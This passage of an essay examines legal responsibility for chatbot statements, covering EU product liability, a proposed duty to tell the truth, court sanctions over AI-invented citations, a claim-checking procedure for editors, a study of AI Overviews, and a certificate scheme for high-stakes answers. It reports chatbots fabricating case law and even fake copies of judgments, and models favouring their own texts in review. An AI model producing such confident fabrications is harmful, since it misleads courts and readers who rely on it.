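| Damage to property, apart from the defective product itself | Property used only for professional purposes |
| Destruction or corruption of private data | Data used for professional purposes |
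| Commercial software, including AI systems | Free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity |

It also excludes information as such. The preamble lists the contents of media files and e-books as examples of things that are not products. A 2021 case under the old rules concerned an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

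The same argument could defeat the claim of the walker on the crossing if the chatbot's sentence is like advice in a newspaper. His lawyers would reply that nobody wrote the sentence and that the software produced it when it malfunctioned, so it is more like the reading of a faulty thermometer. The thermometer comparison seems better for a system that a railway sells to tell people when trains are due, but this is less clear for a general chatbot that summarises medical advice from books. To settle how far the exclusion extends, courts will have to decide whether the text is an instrument's reading or a published statement.

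### Careless speech and a duty to tell the truth

None of these routes deals well with errors that harm many people slightly. Suppose a chatbot's misleading summary of a consumer law costs each of 200,000 readers 50 cents. Together they lose €100,000, but nobody will go to court for 50 cents. Wachter and colleagues are concerned with such cases and with harm that is hard to express in money. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident output that contains subtle inaccuracies, misleading references, oversimplification or bias. They think it is more dangerous than obvious invention because even experts may miss it, and that it could gradually make public knowledge poorer and more uniform.

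Careless speech differs from disinformation because it doesn't require an intent to deceive, and from defamation because it needn't concern anyone's reputation. Wachter and colleagues found few duties to tell the truth in European law. Those that exist mostly bind particular professions, sectors or public institutions and are often vague. They therefore propose a new duty for providers of both general and specialised language models to reduce careless speech, align their models with the truth through open and democratic processes, and draw on plural and representative sources. Their legal starting point is the German autocomplete decision, which the Munich court has since distinguished to impose stricter liability on Google.

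Some evidence supports their concern that readers can't easily check what they read. The AI company Oumi analyzed Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times and found that those using Gemini 3 were right 91% of the time, but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers (The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026).

One reason to resist a general duty of truth is that it could restrict free expression. A regulator that punishes false answers has to decide which answers are false, and a government could use this power against views it dislikes. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat falsehoods in general as unprotected speech. Even a fair regulator might make companies so cautious that their chatbots declined to discuss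 disputed medical questions or recent wars, which would harm users' interest in receiving information.

A supporter of the duty can reply that it would restrict how companies design products, not what people may say or believe. The Munich court gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion in the overview came from an algorithm and so didn't express anyone's conviction. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about the Character.AI chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. These decisions weaken the companies' own claim to free expression, but they don't remove the danger to users if a state decides what every chatbot may tell them about history.

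It can also be hard to establish what is true. The railway can look up when its last train leaves, but historians may disagree for decades about why a war began. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that completely fixing the errors before release would require an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge, and they criticise developers for treating truth as agreement with training data. Their call for plural and representative sources suits the question about the war but could make the answer about the train worse. A representative selection of web pages could favour the outdated 22:10 departure, when only the current timetable should count.

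A narrower duty would avoid some of these difficulties. The law could require companies to test their systems, connect them to authoritative records where these exist, publish how often the systems err or decline to answer, and make clear when an answer is uncertain. A regulator could check whether a company had done this without ruling on questions such as why a war began. But the narrower duty would be a duty of care in producing statements, which is weaker than a duty to tell the truth, and some careless speech would remain lawful.

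### What a successful claim shows

If a claim succeeds, a court can order the company to pay the injured person or to stop making the statement. Liability also gives the company a reason to prevent further errors. But an order usually covers only the parties and the statements in dispute. Moffatt's award didn't compensate other passengers who may have believed the same answer and never complained. The Munich injunction doesn't compensate the publishers or inform people who had already read the overview, and any fine for breaking it would go to the state. A claimant also has to prove what the system produced, so it helps if the traveller saves a copy of the answer before it changes.

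A successful lawsuit over a chatbot's output doesn't show that the chatbot asserted anything. Product liability is the clearest example, because a manufacturer can be liable for a kettle that burns someone even though a kettle makes no statements. Defamation does require a statement, but courts have their own test for one. The Munich judges read the overview as a reasonable and unprejudiced audience would, and held that the speaker's private intention didn't matter. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept the judgment and still deny that the model meant anything. The court itself ruled that Google had expressed an opinion, although nobody held that opinion.

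Losing a case also does not show that nobody made a statement. A clerk who lies about the time of the last train to a passenger who already knows it has made an assertion, but the passenger has lost nothing and has no damages to claim. If a columnist had invented the accusation against Walters and sent it only to Riehl, she would have asserted it, but Walters would still have had to show what harm it had done him.

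## How a person can take responsibility for machine-written text

A person who wants to publish a chatbot's text under her own name can check each sentence and adopt only the ones she can defend. This goes further than vouching for the chatbot's general reliability. She can do it before publishing, whereas a court can act only after someone has made a false statement.

### From draft to signature

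The same procedure works for an editor, a lawyer, a clinician or a researcher:

1. List the factual claims, and split any sentence that makes more than one.
2. Trace each claim to a source that could show whether it is true.
3. Open the source and find the passage.
4. Decide who is competent to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and ask that person.
5. Cut what nobody can support, or mark it as unconfirmed if readers need to know about it.
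6. Sign, and state what the signature covers.
7. Keep the draft, the sources with their dates, and the names of the people who checked them.
8. Correct mistakes publicly, where readers of the original will see the correction.

The list starts from the claims because someone who works through the footnotes will never reach a claim that has none.

Suppose the traveller edits a visitor guide to her town and asks a chatbot for a few lines about evening trains. It produces this paragraph (the sources and figures are invented):

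"The station has had lifts to every platform since 2019 (Town Council notice, 2019). The last train leaves at 22:10 (railway timetable). Evening trains are safer than evening buses (Regional Travel Survey, 2025)."

All three sources exist and deal with the right subject, so a search for invented references would find nothing wrong. She opens them.

| Claim | What she finds | What she does |
|---|---|---|
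| Lifts to every platform since 2019 | The notice announces that the last lift opened in March 2019 | Keeps it |
| The last train leaves at 22:10 | Last year's timetable gives 22:10, but the current one gives 21:50 | Corrects the time and the source |
| Evening trains are safer than evening buses | 84% of the people surveyed felt safe on evening trains; the survey didn't ask about buses | Cuts the comparison |

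She can read a timetable herself, but she asks a colleague who works with surveys to look at the third source. He notices that the interviewers questioned people on evening trains, so they missed anyone who avoids those trains out of fear. He adds that feeling safe is different from being safe. To support the comparison, she would need the number of injuries or crimes per journey on both trains and buses. The comparison may well be true, but she couldn't defend it if a bus company complained.

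The guide therefore reads: "The station has had lifts to every platform since 2019. The last train leaves at 21:50. In a 2025 survey of passengers on evening trains, 84% said they felt safe." She signs it and adds the date she checked it.

A month later, a reader writes that the last train on Sundays leaves at 20:50, which the timetable gave on its next page. The editor went wrong in the first step, because "the last train leaves at 21:50" is a claim about every day of the week and she had checked only the weekdays. She corrects the web page, adds a dated note of what it used to say, and sends a correction slip to the hotels that have printed copies. If she had changed the page silently, people who had already read it would still have the wrong time.

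The slowest step, checking the text against its source, differs between professions. A lawyer has to read the judgment she cites and check that no later court has overruled it. A clinician who signs a summary containing "no known allergies" has to check the patient's record or ask the patient. A researcher whose draft describes an effect as significant has to run the analysis again on her own data.

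### What journals and courts already demand

Major scientific journals don't accept an AI system as an author. An author has to answer for the work after publication by replying to critics, correcting errors or withdrawing the paper, and a language model can't be accountable in this way. Journals usually let researchers use a model for help with writing if they disclose it, but disclosure doesn't transfer any responsibility to the model.

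Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* gives examples of what this responsibility can involve. Researchers at a Korean institute withdrew a paper because AI had made up eleven of its references. Cho Kyung-hyun, an AI researcher at New York University, publicly apologised for invented references in a paper he had co-authored. Another researcher was banned from publishing in journals for three years because of errors in 17 of the roughly 40 references in a study of China's space industry. One source in that study was a real but largely irrelevant Chinese government document on eye health.

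Authors can't count on journals to catch invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented ones. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction. A Columbia University study, cited by a Korean newspaper, found that one in 277 papers in the biomedical database PubMed had invented references in the first seven weeks of 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.

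Courts have enforced a similar duty since *Mata v. Avianca* in June 2023. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* recounts how lawyers in New York cited at least six judgments that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the judgments, the lawyers submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. He punished them partly because they stood by the citations instead of promptly correcting the record.

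On 13 November 2026, the President of the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing anyone before the court. According to the court's press release, *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), her AI-assisted submissions cited nonexistent cases, invented paragraphs in real judgments, and real cases that were irrelevant or plainly contradicted her argument. She admitted that she hadn't checked enough, which the judges called an understatement because she hadn't checked some of the references at all. They held that she should have independently compared every reference and argument with an authoritative source, such as the court's own database.

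This goes beyond showing that a case exists. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new American court rule requiring lawyers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could perhaps satisfy those words by correctly naming a real case that doesn't support her point, but the European judges' standard clearly rules this out.

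Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, keeps the most widely quoted count of such cases. With some exceptions, his database includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports a total of 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. The quarterly number fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by that date. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he doesn't think the total is large, all things considered.

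Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave his total as 712 in late December. His current total includes 1,390 cases from 2026 and 944 from earlier years, so he has apparently added more than 200 older ones since that article. A separate count in Canada is still rising. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

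Penalties vary widely. Of 250 Canadian proceedings, 77% ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a case at the other extreme, *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.* in New York. The defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist, and he kept filing false citations after the judge questioned him about them. The judge ruled against his client by default and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She didn't object to his using AI, but she held that merely citing cases he hadn't read would have broken the rules.

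### Links that do not support the answer

Even someone who intends to check a sentence may stop when she sees that it has a source. Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews shows why that is too early to stop. As Webb (2026) describes in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Oumi used software to enter difficult factual questions into Google and save the overviews and the passages they cited. It then used GPT-5 to assess whether each overview had answered the question correctly, and its own model to assess whether the passages supported every claim in the overview.

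Of the 1,609 overviews written with Gemini 3, 630 (39%) were both correct and fully supported. Another 842 were correct but included at least one claim that the cited passages didn't support.

The 56% mentioned earlier comes from press accounts that misreported the result. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of *correct* answers without full support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56%. In the study, these are shares of *all* the overviews in a comparison of only 158 questions. Among the correct overviews in that comparison, the share rose from about 42% to about 60%. In the larger sample, 842 of the 1,472 correct overviews (57%) lacked full support. The press accounts were right that more than half of the correct answers lack full support, but anyone who wanted to cite the increase would need to check the original study.

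The study also has weaknesses. One unsupported detail was enough to fail an overview, even if its main answer was well supported. Oumi compared the claims with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so the missing support might be elsewhere on the page. People checked only small samples of the judging models' decisions, and Oumi has a commercial interest in such models. Google objected that the questions weren't typical of what people search for. These points make the exact percentages uncertain, but readers still need to check the cited passage.

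Links to sources may not encourage people to check machine-written text. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) cites a preregistered experiment by Knor and colleagues on political search queries. Cues such as cited sources didn't make participants significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer.

Invented references may become rarer. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never produced them. That would make the editor's work harder in one respect. She can often detect an invented case by searching for it and finding nothing, but she has to read a real survey to discover that it doesn't support a sentence.

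### Reviewers who defer and signers without time

The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Such a review takes seconds, but a second model may share the first one's errors. In the analysis that UA.News reports, newer models also favoured their own texts over those of people and other models more strongly than older models did. Specialised tools help, but the UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false or unsupported answers in 17% to 33% of cases.

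A human reviewer may also defer, either to the machine or to a colleague who has already approved the text. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 20% of the errors in a draft. If they work independently, only 4% of the errors get past both. But if the second reviewer accepts the first one's approval half the time without looking, 12% get through:

0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

If he always accepts it, the figure is 20%, and the second signature adds only reassurance. An employer can measure this deference by planting known errors in drafts and comparing how many a reviewer finds with and without a note that someone has already verified the text. The editor can reduce it by giving her colleague the claim and the survey before telling him her assessment or the chatbot's.

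Other people sign without having read the text. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a New York lawsuit in which a lawyer let others use his login to file papers he hadn't written, reviewed or authorised. One brief with his typed signature still contained a chatbot's remark that it had produced "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The magistrate judge treated the remark as evidence that the lawyer had abandoned a duty he couldn't delegate.

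Judges can fail in the same way. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used AI to draft an order on a state law about teaching. The order the court issued contained a non-existent precedent, made-up passages of the law and statements by fictitious people. The judge's court called the errors clerical. In October 2026, an appeals court set aside the later injunction and gave the case to another judge.

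Lack of time can produce the same result without any bad faith. Suppose that a 30-claim report contains two false claims and that checking a claim takes ten minutes. A full check would take five hours. A doctor or manager with 50 minutes can check five claims, and if she picks them at random, the probability that she misses both false ones is

(25/30) × (24/29) ≈ 0.69

She would do better to start with the claims that could do the most harm, such as a drug dose, but she still couldn't honestly sign for all 30. She could sign for the five she checked and mark the rest as unchecked, or she could ask for more time or refuse to sign. If an employer gives her 50 minutes and requires her to sign for all 30, her signature mainly gives the employer someone to blame.

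Other people have time to check the text but lack the legal knowledge to do it fully. In the Canadian count, 83% of the decisions concerned people who were representing themselves, often because they can't afford a lawyer. Many judgments are free to read online, so such a person may be able to find out whether a case exists, but she may not be able to tell whether it supports her argument. This is why the procedure includes establishing who is competent to check the text before anyone signs it. A court can fairly expect her to look up the case, but punishing her like a lawyer for misunderstanding it would be harsh.

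### A certificate before a yes or no

Jülich's March 2026 proposal would require some of this checking before the reader sees an answer. It applies to high-stakes uses, meaning those that can affect public debate or a person's legal status, health or liberty. In these uses, a system could affirm or deny a claim only with a *certificate*, a record of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it would have to return "Undetermined".

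Jülich takes the idea from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that we may assert that a number with a certain property exists only if we can construct one. He thought we need grounds even to assert that a statement is either true or not true. Nobody has shown that the digit 7 appears infinitely often in π, or that it doesn't, so on his view we may not yet assert that it either does or doesn't.

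The proposed system would work as follows:

1. The responsible institutions declare in advance which questions the system covers, which standard and thresholds apply, and which records count as evidence.
2. The system matches a user's question to a definite claim and divides it into conditions.
3. It looks for a record, an official finding or a calculated range of values that settles each condition.
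4. A checking procedure tests whether the material is genuine and applies to this case.
5. The system affirms the claim if it has an adequate certificate for "yes" and none for "no", and denies it in the opposite case. If it has neither or both, it returns "Undetermined" with the reason.
6. People can then challenge the evidence, the choice of conditions or the standard.

If such a scheme covered the traveller's question about the last train, tonight's entry in the railway's timetable could serve as the certificate. Last year's timetable is genuine, but it would fail the fourth step because it doesn't apply to tonight.

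Jülich imagines a government minister who leased oil reserves to a company on generous terms, amid rumours that the company had paid him. Citizens ask a chatbot whether he is guilty of serious corruption. One of the six conditions in the declared standard is that the payment was worth at least $500,000. The system calculates a range that the payment's true value must lie in. The condition holds if the bottom of the range is at least $500,000, fails if the top is below that amount, and otherwise remains undecided.

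| Condition | Before an official inquiry | After the inquiry's report |
|---|---|---|
| He held the office | Met | Met |
| He awarded the leases | Met | Met |
| He received the payment | Open, because the records are incomplete | Met |
| The terms were below market value | Open, because there is no adequate valuation | Met |
| The payment was worth at least $500,000 | Open: $300,000 to $800,000 | Met: $760,000 to $840,000 |
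| He awarded the leases in return for the payment | Open, because there is no official finding | Met, by the inquiry's finding |
| Answer | Undetermined | Affirmed |

Under the scoring rule for abstention described earlier, a model should answer once its confidence passes a set level. Jülich's rule is stricter. Even a system that was 99% confident before the inquiry would have to return "Undetermined". He argues that citizens can learn from a good record how often the system is right, but not what supports this accusation against this man.

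A short proof in the paper shows why the third answer, "Undetermined", is necessary. If a system gave a certified "yes" or "no" to every question in its scope, running it would be a method for settling all those questions. Where no such method exists, the system's designers must allow answers without certificates, treat a lack of proof as a "no", remove the difficult questions from the scope, or accept "Undetermined". Jülich recommends the last. He also warns that a low rate of "Undetermined" may mean only that someone has narrowed the scope or relaxed the standard.

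The scheme would be expensive because somebody has to maintain the records and run the checks. Users would also get fewer definite answers, especially when they need them immediately. A benefits office with a legal deadline must still decide a claim when the system returns "Undetermined", so it needs a separate rule for such cases. People who are poorly covered by official records would probably get this answer more often and wait longer. Jülich wants institutions to track how often different groups get it and guarantee a route to a timely human decision.

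The scheme could also be unfair to innocent people. The system needs only one payment that meets all the conditions to affirm that the minister was corrupt, but to deny it, the system has to exclude every payment and official act that could qualify, which may be impossible. An honest minister might therefore remain "Undetermined" for years, and many readers would take that as a hint of guilt. Jülich suggests that the system should also assess specific allegations, each naming a particular payment and act, which it could deny as soon as one condition failed.

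More basically, the system must identify the claims it is making. That is manageable if it fills in a fixed form, but Jülich acknowledges that he hasn't solved the problem for free-flowing prose. A chatbot could list the minister's holidays with oil executives and leave readers to draw the conclusion. The scheme would catch the insinuation only if it recognised it as a claim. A certificate also shows only that an answer meets the declared standard. If the company had bribed the members of the inquiry too, their false finding could still meet that standard.

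The scheme doesn't remove the need for human reviewers either. When a certificate relies on a written report, someone or something other than the model that extracted the finding must confirm that the report contains it. Unless the inquiry publishes its findings in a structured form, Jülich assigns this to an accountable checker who documents the review. The checker would do much the same work as the editor with her travel survey, and could be just as short of time or ready to defer. Jülich doesn't claim that a certificate takes responsibility. In his example, a citizen accepts that the minister took payments for the leases but asks who set the threshold at $500,000 and why, and the institutions that chose the figure have to answer.
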